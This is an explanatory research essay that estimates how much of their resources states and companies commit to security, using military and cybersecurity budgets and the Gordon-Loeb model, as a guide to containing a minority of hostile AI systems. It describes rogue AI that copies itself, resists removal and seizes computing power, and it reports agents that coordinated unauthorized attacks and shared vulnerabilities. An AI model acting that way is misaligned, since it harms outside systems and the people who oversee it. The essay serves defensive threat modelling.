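# How much of their resources defenders commit to security, in peace and in war

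## Defining the share to be estimated

The mobilization share is the fraction of its total resources that a defender commits to security in a given period. It is most familiar as a state's military budget as a percentage of national income, but the same ratio applies to a company's spending on computer security or a government's effort against an epidemic. Defenders are usually richer than whoever threatens them, but they usually spend most of what they have on other things, so total wealth is a poor predictor of the outcome of a contest. If one side holds 99% of all resources and commits 1% of them, it brings 0.99% of the total to the fight, slightly less than an opponent that holds the remaining 1% and commits all of it.

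Researchers in AI safety ask what would happen if a few AI systems turned against people while most did not. One argument favouring the majority rests on a premise Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something equivalent and gain about as much. On that premise, a majority with 99% of the resources amounts to 99 such groups, but they have to compete for that influence. Christiano allowed that people who care less than average about the long term count for less in this competition, which may give unaligned systems a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, replying under the post, objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's value. The size of the advantage depends on how much of its wealth the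 majority puts into the competition.

### Aligned and misaligned AI systems

Here, an AI system is a trained model together with the software that lets it act, for example by running code, using the internet or starting more copies of itself. It is aligned when it behaves as the people responsible for it intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society as a whole.

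Training shapes a model's goals, which developers do not write out line by line. It can go wrong because the goal that developers reward is a poor stand-in for the one they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. A model can also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location.

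*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a range of misalignment, with loophole-seeking in the middle and durable objectives incompatible with human control at the far end. Studies have not demonstrated such objectives in deployed frontier models, but agents can cause harm together without them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) recounts an incident in which agents at OpenAI, in pursuit of reward, set up a message board on the company's internal infrastructure, traded discoveries about vulnerabilities and coordinated unauthorized attacks on outside systems.

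In the more severe case to be estimated, a small group of hostile AI systems acquires resources and resists removal. The aligned majority, meaning the AI systems that act as intended and the people who run them, together hold most of the resources. Their task is containment, which means finding the hostile systems, cutting off their computing power and money, and stopping their growth.

### The denominator: which resources

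The usual measure of a state's total resources is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything the country produces in a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) divides a country's military spending by its GDP and calls the result the military burden. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* describes this figure as a rough indicator of the share of national resources that the military absorbs.

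The share depends on the denominator. According to SIPRI's *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, the world's military burden in 2025 was 2.5% of GDP, while military spending averaged 6.9% of government expenditure. Ukraine's military spending equalled 40% of its GDP in 2025, but the share falls to about 32% if the denominator also includes the $52.2 billion that its partners supplied for its state budget. Counting people instead of money would give yet another share, because conscripts cost a government less than the value of the civilian work they give up.

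For a contest among AI systems, the nearest equivalent of GDP is computing power, because developers need it both to train a model and to run copies of it. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, which compare every chip with a widely used Nvidia processor. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total above 15 million in January 2026, drawing more than 10 gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total that the research group could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's stock.

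Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* treats owning chips and being able to use them as separate questions. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has no access to a large portion of Google's chips, because Google rents them out or assigns them to other work. A laboratory that wanted to turn a tenth of the industry's computing power to containment would need the consent of the chips' owners and of the owners' other customers. The ownership data also omit some chips, and an attacker might well be using those.

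Computing power is a better denominator than GDP for the final estimate, because containment would use it and both sides would fight over it. But nearly all the historical evidence is expressed as a percentage of GDP. Applying those percentages to computing power assumes that people who control chips would give them up about as readily as taxpayers give up income, an assumption that needs to be justified separately.

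### The numerator: what counts as security

A yearly budget is a flow, while a fleet of warships or a stock of chips accumulates over many years. Counting chip-hours makes the two comparable. A defender that diverts 10% of its chips for one month gives up about 0.8% of its computing power for the year, but its mobilization share during that month is 10%. If the contest lasts a month, the relevant figure is 10%. Any share therefore needs a stated period. A defender that prepared heavily in earlier years is also stronger than its current spending implies.

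Budgets also differ from outlays, which are the safer measure where they have been recorded. SIPRI reports that the United States allocated $127 billion to its Department of Defense in supplementary funds for Ukraine-related support between 2022 and 2025, and had disbursed $65.1 billion by the end of 2025. An analyst who treated the allocation as spending would have overstated it by nearly a factor of two. Recent entries in military databases carry a similar risk because they rest on adopted budgets, which governments often revise later.

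A harder choice is whether to count all security spending or only what would work against the threat in question. SIPRI includes soldiers' pensions, leaves out civil defence and veterans' benefits, and warns that spending is an input with no direct relation to military capability. According to SIPRI, weapons and other specifically military equipment, including research, make up no more than a third of the total; much of the rest is pay. Governments also stretch the definition. NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise their target to 5% of GDP by 2035, of which up to 1.5 points can go to loosely defined "defence- and security-related spending". Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily.

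The usable part could be even smaller against hostile AI systems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary who weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment. An AI system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power may not respond to sanctions, legal liability or even force. A nuclear submarine, for example, counts towards a state's military burden but contributes almost nothing to containing such a system.

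The broad count, total security spending, is evidence of how much people will give up when they feel threatened. A comparison with the resources the attacker brings should use the narrow count, which includes only usable spending.

Some of the largest losses from defence never appear in a budget. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers responses in which operators disable infrastructure to stop a rogue system, and warns that the system would probably stay quiet afterwards while the operators felt a strong temptation to switch everything back on. The temptation comes from lost output. Turning off a fifth of the world's AI chips for two weeks would forgo about 0.8% of a year's computing power. That loss belongs in the mobilization share because the defender has given up the resource, just as if it had spent it. However, the shutdown offsets the attacker only if it reaches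 the machines the attacker is using, and one that misses them forgoes just as much computing power.

Putting these choices together:

mobilization share = (security spending actually made + output given up for security) ÷ (all resources the defender controls)

with the top and bottom in the same unit and over the same period.

### The break-even share

The break-even share is the mobilization share at which the defender's effort just offsets the attacker's. Set the world's total resources at 1. The attacker holds a fraction r and commits a share a of it, so its effort is a·r. The cost ratio, k, is the number of units of defensive effort needed to offset one unit of hostile effort, which makes the effort required k·a·r. The defender holds the remaining 1 − r and commits a share d, supplying d·(1 − r). Setting supply equal to requirement and solving for d gives

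d = k·a·r / (1 − r)

| Attacker's fraction of resources (r) | Share the attacker commits (a) | Cost ratio (k) | Break-even share (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 10 | 10.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 10 | 5.1% |
| 5% | 100% | 3 | 15.8% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 | 1.0% |

An attacker with 1% of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalent chips would have 150,000. At a cost ratio of 10, the defender would need 1.5 million, or about 30% of what Google holds.

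We make the cautious assumption that the attacker commits all its resources to attack. In practice, hostile systems hiding inside ordinary data centres would have to keep doing ordinary work to avoid notice, and that work would not count as attack.

For small r, the break-even share rises almost in proportion to both r and the cost ratio k, so a tenfold error in k changes the estimated share by a factor of about ten. The formula can also be solved for k to find the highest cost ratio at which a given commitment breaks even. Against a fully committed attacker with 1% of resources, a defender that commits 2.5%, the world's present military burden, breaks even only if k is below about 2.5. At k = 99, the defender would need to commit everything it has. If the attacker has 5% of resources, the defender would reach that limit at k = 19.

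Two considerations suggest that k is above 1. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares rogue agents to insurgents, small groups that are effective partly because they stay hidden within a much larger population, so the defender has to search everywhere for them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI can ignore it. Two other considerations point to a lower k. The defenders own the buildings and the power supply, and *Interactive Alignment* also argues that the surrounding agents can act as a distributed detection system, much as civilians with information can decide a counterinsurgency. These considerations don't determine a value for k, so the table runs from 1 to 10.

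### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a single moment, but hostile AI systems could multiply over time. Crawley and Tanaka model a population of N agents that repeatedly try to take over computers and start more agents. In each interval, a joint attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN agents on average. The population also loses a fraction μ of its agents per interval to detection, shutdown or exhausted budgets, so it grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. If a success adds one agent for every two that exist and the population loses 10% of its agents per interval, it grows when the chance of success is above 20%.

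When agents work separately, that chance does not depend on their number, and there is no critical population. When they collaborate, the chance rises with their number, so a rate of removal that shrinks a small group can fail to shrink a larger group of identical agents. Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy model, not a prediction. It assumes that chips never run short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, and relaxing either assumption would help the defender. The model is still a reason to treat any break-even share as valid only for the date it was calculated.

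Skill is also missing, and equal numbers of chips do not give equal strength if one side runs better models on them or plans better. Wei Dai made a version of this point against Christiano, arguing that an AI that defers to its users' mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without such limits. An analyst can account for a steady difference in skill by adjusting k. Surprise is harder to account for, because a defender that does not know it has an opponent commits nothing extra, however much it would commit if it knew.

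The formula fits a single decisive blow worst of all, because it adds up effort as if every unit met another unit. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes attackers who may break the whole defence by winning in just one domain. The cost ratio can account for part of this too, since a defender that must guard five targets at full strength against an attacker free to choose among them starts at k = 5. But if one success ends the contest, matching the attacker on average does not protect the defender, and the break-even share is then a minimum.

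The estimate therefore compares the resources containment would require with what defenders have been willing to commit. It starts with peacetime military budgets, then cybersecurity budgets, as evidence of routine commitment. It then makes a deduction for free-riding, the tendency to contribute less when others' contributions protect you too. The world wars provide an upper limit. Responses to small attackers and outbreaks narrow the range, since commitment depends on the stake, the fraction of its resources or output that a defender believes it could lose. The mobilization lag, the time from the first available warning to usable defensive output, determines how much of the promised effort arrives in time to matter. Present spending on containing AI systems is the starting point from which an aligned majority would have to expand.

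## Reading peacetime military budgets

Military budgets show what people pay each year for protection against an enemy who may never attack. According to SIPRI, the world's governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, or $352 per person. This was 2.5% of world GDP, or about 2.3% excluding Ukraine, Russia and Israel, which were at war.

The average conceals a wide spread, as SIPRI's figures for some countries that were not fighting a major war at home show.

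| Country | Burden in 2016 (% of GDP) | Burden in 2025 (% of GDP) | Change in spending, 2016–25, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5.7 | 8.8 | +89% |
| Poland | 1.9 | 4.5 | +207% |
| United States | 3.4 | 3.1 | +11% |
| South Korea | 2.3 | 2.6 | +30% |
| Germany | 1.1 | 2.3 | +118% |
| China (estimated) | 1.7 | 1.7 | +62% |
| Japan | 0.9 | 1.4 | +61% |
| Switzerland | 0.7 | 0.8 | +29% |
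| World | 2.2 | 2.5 | +41% |

Wealth explains little of this. Switzerland could easily afford Poland's burden, but it has friendly neighbours, while Poland borders both Ukraine and Russia.

The last column shows why growth in spending is a poor measure of willingness to commit resources. China spent 62% more in 2025 than in 2016, but its economy grew about as fast, so its mobilization share did not change. The United States spent more in real terms while its share fell. The mobilization share measures sacrifice, so it does not capture how much stronger China's armed forces have become, which an opponent would still have to take into account.

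The world figure also gives more weight to large economies, while SIPRI's regional averages appear to count every state equally. The average for the Americas is 1.2%, even though the United States accounts for 90% of the region's spending and has a burden of 3.1%. The typical state therefore commits less than 2.5%. When a few owners hold most of a defender's resources, as they do with computing power, the weighted figure is the better guide.

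Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) gives more recent estimates for NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states. In July 2026, NATO projected that its European members and Canada would together spend 2.53% of GDP that year and the United States 3.17%. Lithuania's projected share was the highest at 5.33%, up from 0.88% in 2014.

### How high peacetime spending has gone

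Today's military burdens are high by the standards of the past generation. SIPRI reports that the world's burden in 2025 was the highest since 2009. Germany spent more than 2% of GDP for the first time since 1990, and Japan's 1.4% was its highest share since 1958.

During the Cold War, the United States spent roughly 9% of its GDP on defence in the late 1960s, when it was fighting in Vietnam, and roughly 6% in the mid-1980s, when it was fighting no major war. The 6% figure is the better guide to what a rich democracy is willing to spend in peacetime against an enemy it takes seriously. Before 1914, in the middle of an arms race, the European great powers mostly spent somewhere between 2% and 5% of national income. Those older percentages are less certain, because governments did not compile national income then and historians have had to reconstruct it. SIPRI's database and NATO's published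 tables both start in 1949.

A few states today spend as large a share of GDP on their militaries as the Cold War powers did, without fighting a major war. Algeria, which has a long-standing dispute with Morocco over Western Sahara, spends 8.8%. Oman spends 5.7% and Kuwait 4.7%. All three governments earn large revenues from oil and gas, so they can raise military spending without taking most of the money from taxpayers. Lithuania and Poland lack such revenues but still spend 4% to 5%, with a war under way near their borders.

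This evidence suggests a range of 1% to 3% for states that feel reasonably safe and 4% to 6% for those that fear a powerful neighbour. Anything near 9% is exceptional. All these states faced other states whose armies voters could see and count, so the percentages don't measure what people would pay to defend against an opponent whose existence was in doubt.

### Police and public order

Military budgets are only part of what a society routinely spends on security, and often the less relevant part when the threat is small and hidden. European Union governments spend roughly 1.7% of GDP on public order and safety, a category in official accounts that covers police, fire services, courts and prisons. About half of that goes to the police. A European country that spends 2.3% of GDP on its military therefore commits about 4% of GDP to military and domestic security combined.

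Adding the two figures causes little double counting. NATO (2026) includes police, coast guards and interior-ministry troops only in proportion to the forces that have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad under military command. SIPRI applies a similar test to paramilitary forces. Some forces, such as Italy's carabinieri, a police force with military status, can still appear under both headings.

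Police officers and judges, like soldiers, already have work to do. A government that moved a tenth of its police to a new threat would redirect resources worth less than 0.1% of GDP, and would respond more slowly to ordinary crime.

### Why SIPRI and NATO disagree

According to SIPRI, 23 of NATO's 32 members spent at least 2% of GDP on their militaries in 2025. NATO's *The Secretary General’s Annual Report 2025* (2026), using information available up to 16 March 2026, put all 31 members with armed forces at 2% or more. By July the alliance had revised three of them to below 2%, leaving 28.

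CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) counts only 31 allies because Iceland, one of the missing members, has no armed forces. Differing definitions of military spending probably don't explain the rest, since NATO's and SIPRI's are close. Both include military pensions and research and leave out civil defence.

NATO's definition is wider than SIPRI's in some respects. It includes pensions for retired civilian staff and the cost of destroying old weapons, while SIPRI's excludes weapon destruction and mentions pensions only for military personnel. SIPRI's is wider on foreign aid because it counts military aid as spending by the donor, whereas NATO counts aid to a partner country such as Ukraine only when the money passes through an approved trust fund that the alliance manages.

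SIPRI found that American military spending fell by 7.5% in real terms in 2025, mainly because Washington sharply cut its financial military aid to other countries. NATO's tables show a fall of only 1.4%, probably because they treat aid differently.

Aid cannot explain why NATO reports more members above 2% of GDP than SIPRI does, because counting aid would raise SIPRI's figures. Comparing individual countries is more informative.

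| Country | SIPRI, 2025 | NATO, March 2026 estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | $37.5 billion (1.6%) | $45.6 billion (2.00%) |
| Türkiye | $30.0 billion (1.9%) | $36.4 billion (2.33%) |
| Italy | $48.1 billion (1.9%) | $51.2 billion (2.01%) |
| United States | $954 billion (3.1%) | $980 billion (3.19%) |
| Spain | $40.2 billion (2.1%) | $37.9 billion (2.00%) |
| Poland | $46.8 billion (4.5%) | $44.4 billion (4.30%) |

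NATO's figures are higher for some countries and SIPRI's for others. Canada, Türkiye and Italy fall above or below the 2% line depending on the source. For Canada, the gap in the table is about $8 billion, or 0.35% of GDP. SIPRI puts the gap at $5.0 billion, presumably using a different NATO estimate, and adds that the alliance has not disclosed what the extra spending covers. NATO does not publish the detailed data behind its totals, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is right.

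Small disagreements about the figures can change which countries meet the 2% target. In NATO's March tables, twelve members are between 2.00% and 2.07%, five of them at exactly 2.00%. Governments under pressure to reach a target have good reason to land just above it, and a small change in spending or GDP is then enough to move them below. The number of countries above the threshold is therefore a poor measure of effort, and the alliance-wide percentage is much steadier.

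Spending figures can also change substantially after the year has ended. NATO (2025), in tables compiled that June, expected Albania to spend 2.01% of GDP in 2025, Slovenia 2.02% and Czechia 2.00%. The March 2026 estimates were almost the same, but the July figures were 1.48%, 1.57% and 1.86%. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, explains that the July figures use official spending data instead of the governments' plans. Albania and Slovenia had each spent about a quarter less than expected.

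A third source of confusion is NATO's loose category of "defence- and security-related" spending. ICDS cites Estonia's prime minister, who told the July summit that his country already invested almost 7% of GDP in defence. Only 5.4 points of that were core defence, and NATO estimated the core figure at 5.1%. The rest covers things like civil preparedness and protecting infrastructure. It is not comparable with any older military burden, though some of it might be more useful than tanks against an unfamiliar threat.

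SIPRI's series is safer for comparing NATO members with other countries, because it applies one method to all of them. NATO's tables are more useful for seeing what the money is spent on.

### Current and constant prices

Reports of NATO's July release appear to conflict on American defence spending in 2026, the world's largest military budget. Donmez (2026), writing for the Anadolu news agency, puts it at $1.03 trillion, while *Rapport* (2026), in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, puts it at $850 billion.

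The price basis explains the difference. ICDS also reports $850 billion and states that the figure is in constant 2021 prices, meaning NATO has removed the effect of inflation since 2021. Donmez does not name a price basis, but gives the alliance's 2025 total as $1.63 trillion. That matches the March table in current prices ($1,637 billion), not the one in 2021 prices ($1,413 billion).

The gap is also about the size that inflation would produce. NATO's March figures for American spending in 2025 were $980 billion in current prices and $838 billion in 2021 prices, a ratio of 1.17. The ratio for 2026 is 1.21, and one more year of inflation at 3% to 4% would account for the increase.

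Mixing current prices with 2021 prices produces false conclusions. Comparing American spending of $980 billion for 2025, in current prices, with $850 billion for 2026, in 2021 prices, suggests a cut of 13%, although spending is due to rise by about 1% after inflation. The same mistake distorts percentages of GDP. Spending in 2025 was 3.19% of GDP when both figures use the same prices. Dividing spending in 2021 prices by GDP in current prices gives 2.7%, and the reverse gives 3.7%.

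### From the total budget to the usable share

A military burden overstates what a state could spend on a new threat, because most of the money already has a purpose. Personnel costs took 35% of the average NATO member's spending in 2025, down from almost 60% in 2014, according to CSIS. They include pensions, which pay for past service. Money for nuclear forces is equally hard to redirect. In 2025, the United States allocated $9.9 billion to the Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, according to SIPRI.

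Standing commitments take up much of the remainder. NATO members take turns patrolling the airspace of the eastern allies and keep naval groups in the Baltic, and those aircraft and ships can't be used elsewhere without leaving a gap. Such forces can still move quickly when a new danger resembles an old one. After a series of incidents involving undersea cables and other infrastructure in the Baltic, NATO launched a surveillance operation in January 2025. It already had the right equipment, so ships, submarines and patrol aircraft were in place within weeks.

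The United States makes a good worked example, because NATO breaks its spending down by category. The burden of 3.19% of GDP in 2025 divides as follows:

| Category | Share of defence spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel, including pensions | 27.3% | 0.87% |
| Infrastructure | 1.9% | 0.06% |
| Equipment and its development | 29.7% | 0.95% |
| Operations, maintenance, other research and the rest | 41.1% | 1.31% |

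Excluding personnel and infrastructure leaves 2.26% of GDP, or about $694 billion. Most of this is already committed to ships and aircraft under construction, and to the fuel and spare parts that keep existing forces running. If the government could redirect between a tenth and a quarter of the $694 billion within a year, the usable share would be between 0.23% and 0.56% of GDP, or $69 billion to $173 billion.

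No published source gives that fraction, and the result depends heavily on it. One recent case suggests that a quarter is on the high side. After a brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India raised its air force's budget for operations and personnel 18% above the original plan. Circumstances favoured a large increase, because India had just been in combat, its air force was built to fight Pakistan, and adding to a service's budget is easier than taking money from another programme.

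Removing all personnel costs makes the estimate too low, because some people already on the payroll, such as those in cyber commands, could start work on an unfamiliar threat at once. If a tenth of American personnel spending were usable, it would add a little under 0.1% of GDP.

Two countries with similar military burdens can have quite different amounts left after paying personnel. In the same tables, Italy's burden was 2.01% of GDP, about three-fifths of the American one, but personnel took 54% of Italian spending. That left Italy with 0.93% of GDP for everything else, two-fifths of the 2.32% the United States had left.

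The deduction lowers the break-even cost ratio considerably. Against a fully committed attacker with 1% of all resources, a defender that used the whole American burden would break even at a cost ratio of about 3.2. With only the usable share, it would break even at a ratio between 0.2 and 0.6, so each unit of its effort would have to offset roughly two to four units of the attacker's. Redirecting an existing peacetime budget is therefore unlikely to be enough on its own, unless defence takes much less effort than attack.

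A frightened government would also increase its military spending, and recent increases suggest by how much. Apart from Ukraine's, the largest one-year increases in military spending as a share of GDP that SIPRI recorded for 2025 were 1.4 percentage points in Azerbaijan and 1.0 point each in Norway and Denmark. If the United States added one point and spent all of it on the new threat, its usable share would rise to between 1.2% and 1.6% of GDP, enough at best to break even at a cost ratio of about one and a half. Norway and Denmark increased their spending in the fourth year of a large war in Europe, in response to a danger their voters already understood.

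## Reading cybersecurity budgets

Cybersecurity resembles containing hostile AI systems more than conventional defence does. The attackers are usually few and hidden, they operate on the defender's own computers, and most of the defenders are companies, which also own most AI chips. But companies rarely publish their security budgets, so the figures come mainly from surveys of the executives in charge, usually called chief information security officers (CISOs).

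### What organizations report

IANS, which advises corporate security teams, and Artico Search, which recruits their leaders, survey chief information security officers (CISOs) every year. Their *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* draws on 587 CISOs, 88% of them in the United States. On average, security took 10.9% of their IT budgets in 2025, down from 11.9% in 2024. Security budgets still grew by 4%, but the share fell because IT spending grew faster.

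Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports budget growth of 5% in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* describes the sample as 500 American executives and reports median growth of zero. Both figures can be correct if Jones's figure is a mean, because large increases at a minority of companies could raise the mean even though 55% of companies kept their budgets flat or cut them.

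ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveys organizations in sectors that EU law treats as highly critical, such as energy, banking and health. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) surveyed 1,080 professionals, mostly at large enterprises. The median organization spent 9% of its IT budget on security, the same share as in the previous edition, ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, which recorded a rise of 1.9 percentage points in 2023.

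Retail and hospitality companies share information about threats through an association called RH-ISAC. RH-ISAC and IANS's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) surveyed 201 CISOs in those industries in December 2025. Their companies spent a much smaller share of their IT budgets on security than the companies in the larger IANS survey did, but about the same share of their revenue.

| Survey | Who answered | Security as a share of IT | Security as a share of revenue |
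|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | 587 CISOs, mostly American | 10.9% (average) | 0.69% (average) |
| Philippou and colleagues | 1,080 professionals in critical EU sectors | 9% (median) | none given |
| RH-ISAC and IANS | 201 retail and hospitality CISOs | 5.8% (average) | 0.75% (average) |

Larger organizations tend to commit a smaller share of their resources to security. According to Jones, annual security budgets run from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. At those two thresholds, the budgets equal 1% and 0.3% of revenue. The European data show the same tendency. The average organization in the sample spent €6.9 million on security and €94.6 million on IT, so security made up 7.3% of the sample's total IT spending, less than the median organization's 9%. As with military burdens,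 the weighted figure, 7.3%, is the better guide for computing power.

Who publishes a survey also matters. In Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), 97% of 201 American security leaders had increased their budgets over the past year, compared with fewer than half of the executives in the 2026 IANS survey. Cognizant sells technology services, including security, and benefits if customers believe their competitors are spending more. Differences in sampling could also explain part of the gap.

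### Converting a share of IT into a share of revenue

A company's IT budget is only a small part of its resources. To express security spending as a share of revenue, an analyst can multiply two ratios:

security share of revenue = security share of IT × IT share of revenue

For a single company, multiplying IT's share of revenue by security's share of IT spending gives security's exact share of revenue. If IT takes 4% of revenue and security takes 10% of IT spending, security takes 0.4% of revenue. Multiplying survey averages often gives the wrong result, even when both come from the same survey. RH-ISAC and IANS put average IT spending at 3.9% of revenue and average security spending at 5.8% of IT spending, which multiply to 0.23%. The average they reported for security's share of revenue is 0.75%, more than three times as much.

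They offer two explanations. Respondents may have estimated their answers, and the averages use the midpoints of ranges and exclude companies that reported spending more than 10% of revenue on IT or more than 10% of their IT budget on security. There is also an arithmetical reason. Suppose one company spends 2% of revenue on IT and 5% of its IT budget on security, while another spends 10% and 15%. The two companies spend 0.1% and 1.5% of revenue on security, an average of 0.8%. Multiplying the average IT share (6%) by the average security share of IT (10%) gives 0.6%, which is lower because the company that spends more of its revenue on IT also spends a larger share of its IT budget on security.

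Combining two surveys makes the problem worse. Security takes 10.9% of IT budgets in the IANS and Artico Search survey, and IT takes 3.9% of the retailers' revenue. Multiplying the two gives 0.43% of revenue for security, well below the share that either survey found. The retailers' ratio does not fit the IANS sample, because 42% of its companies are in finance or technology and depend heavily on computers. Dividing that survey's figure for security's share of revenue, 0.69%, by its 10.9% suggests that IT takes around 6% of revenue in the sample.

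Reported shares of revenue are more reliable than shares an analyst could calculate by multiplying other figures, but their average can still mislead about the typical company. Over half of the retail and hospitality CISOs reported spending no more than 0.5% of revenue on security, while a minority reporting several percent pulled the average up to 0.75%.

### World spending as a share of GDP

The research company Gartner forecasts what customers worldwide will pay for security products and services. In July 2025, it expected $213 billion for that year and $240 billion for 2026 (Gartner, 2025). *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales et al., 2025) raised the 2026 figure to $244 billion that September. Software Strategies Blog, working from Gartner's September 2026 dataset, gives $247.5 billion. All three figures for 2026 are about 0.2% of world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion, and less than a tenth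 of world military spending.

Gartner's figures understate total effort because they cover network security, services and software but have no category for the salaries of a company's own security staff. In the 2025 IANS survey, staff and compensation made up 39% of security budgets. If that share held worldwide, the total would be around $400 billion, or a third of a percent of GDP. This estimate combines two sources in the same way that failed above, so it shows only that leaving out salaries is unlikely to change the order of magnitude.

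Gartner's figures also imply a much lower security share of IT spending than the surveys do. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide IT spending of $6.37 trillion in 2026, and the $247.5 billion for security is 3.9% of that. Missing salaries account for part of the difference. The IT total also includes the data centres that companies are building for AI, which can cost billions of dollars each without needing a proportionate increase in security staff.

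The choice of denominator changes the estimated mobilization share by a factor of about fifty. The last column below gives the highest cost ratio at which each share would break even against a fully committed attacker with 1% of all resources.

| Measure | Mobilization share | Highest break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world GDP, Gartner's figures | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Share of revenue, 2025 IANS survey | 0.69% | 0.7 |
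| Share of world IT spending, Gartner's figures | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| Share of IT budgets, 2025 IANS survey | 10.9% | 10.8 |

Security's share of IT spending is the closest match for a contest over computing power, because it compares security with the cost of the systems it protects. It still overestimates what defenders could use against a new threat, because security teams already spend the money on keeping out ordinary criminals. Only 11% of CISOs in the 2025 IANS survey considered their teams adequately staffed.

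The budgets do show how quickly companies shift money to a new concern. Nearly 90% of the retail and hospitality CISOs expected spending on AI security to rise, largely by reallocating existing budgets. According to Infosecurity Magazine, software rose from 29% to 35% of security budgets between the 2025 and 2026 IANS surveys, mainly because of AI. Security takes 10.9% of IT spending, so a shift of six percentage points is worth about 0.7% of IT spending. That would break even with the same attacker only at a cost ratio below about 0.7, little better than the ratio for the usable part of the American military budget. The two surveys had different respondents, so some of the shift may not be real.

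### How a firm decides what to spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), proposed what became the standard model of this decision. It describes a firm protecting one set of information over one period, and has three components:

- Vulnerability (v) is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- The potential loss (L) is the cost of a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one.
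- The breach function, S(z), is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm spends an extra amount z. It starts at v and falls as z rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

Without extra spending, the firm expects to lose v·L. Spending z reduces the expected loss to S(z)·L, so the net benefit is

(v − S(z))·L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

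Suppose an attack is certain, and without security spending it succeeds half the time. If success costs the firm $10 million, the expected loss is $5 million. Let the breach function be S(z) = 0.5/(z + 1), where z is security spending in millions of dollars. The firm's total cost is then 5/(z + 1) + z. Setting the derivative to zero gives (z + 1)² = 5, so the firm minimizes its total cost at z = √5 − 1, or about $1.24 million.

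Security spending equal to 25% of the expected loss cuts the probability of a breach from 50% to 22% and the expected loss to $2.24 million. Spending another $1 million would reduce the expected loss by only $0.69 million, so the firm is better off accepting the remaining risk.

Gordon and Loeb found that, for two classes of breach function, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The first class is S(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effective spending is and β is at least 1. The second is S(z) = v^(αz + 1). In the first class, the maximum depends on β. It is 25% when β = 1, as in the example above, and about 30% when β = 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows.

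In the second class, a very vulnerable firm may do best to spend nothing. With α = 1 and a potential loss of $10 million, a firm with vulnerability 0.5 should spend $1.79 million. If its vulnerability is 0.9, the first $1 million reduces the probability of a breach only to 0.81, which cuts the expected loss by $0.9 million, less than the firm spent. A defender could reason the same way about hostile AI systems and give up on the machines that are hardest to protect. This may be sensible for a company's old servers, but it would be a serious mistake if the attacker could use those machines to multiply.

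The 37% limit can be used to work out how large a loss an aligned majority would have to expect before it committed the break-even share to security. Against an attacker with 1% of resources and a cost ratio of 10, that share is 10.1%. A majority that followed the limit would commit that much only if it expected to lose at least 27% of everything it had, for example because it saw a 27% chance of losing everything. At a cost ratio of 1, an expected loss of 2.7% would be enough. The model assumes that the defender cares only about average losses, and people facing a small chance of total ruin might reasonably commit more.

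Many firms set their security budgets without calculating expected losses, so the budgets don't show how much firms expect to lose. In the European survey, 70% of organizations named regulatory compliance as the main driver of their security investment.

### Where the 37% limit fails

The limit depends on the shape of the breach function, and critics soon found functions for which it fails. Kjell Hausken (2006) examined a logistic function, for which the first dollars achieve little, later ones achieve much more, and returns then diminish. With this function, the best policy is to spend nothing when vulnerability is low and a substantial amount once it passes a threshold. That amount can exceed 37% of the expected loss.

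Hausken's function drops the assumption that returns diminish from the start. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), kept the original assumptions and still built a case in which the optimum reaches 50%. After relaxing them slightly, he found cases in which the optimum comes arbitrarily close to 100%.

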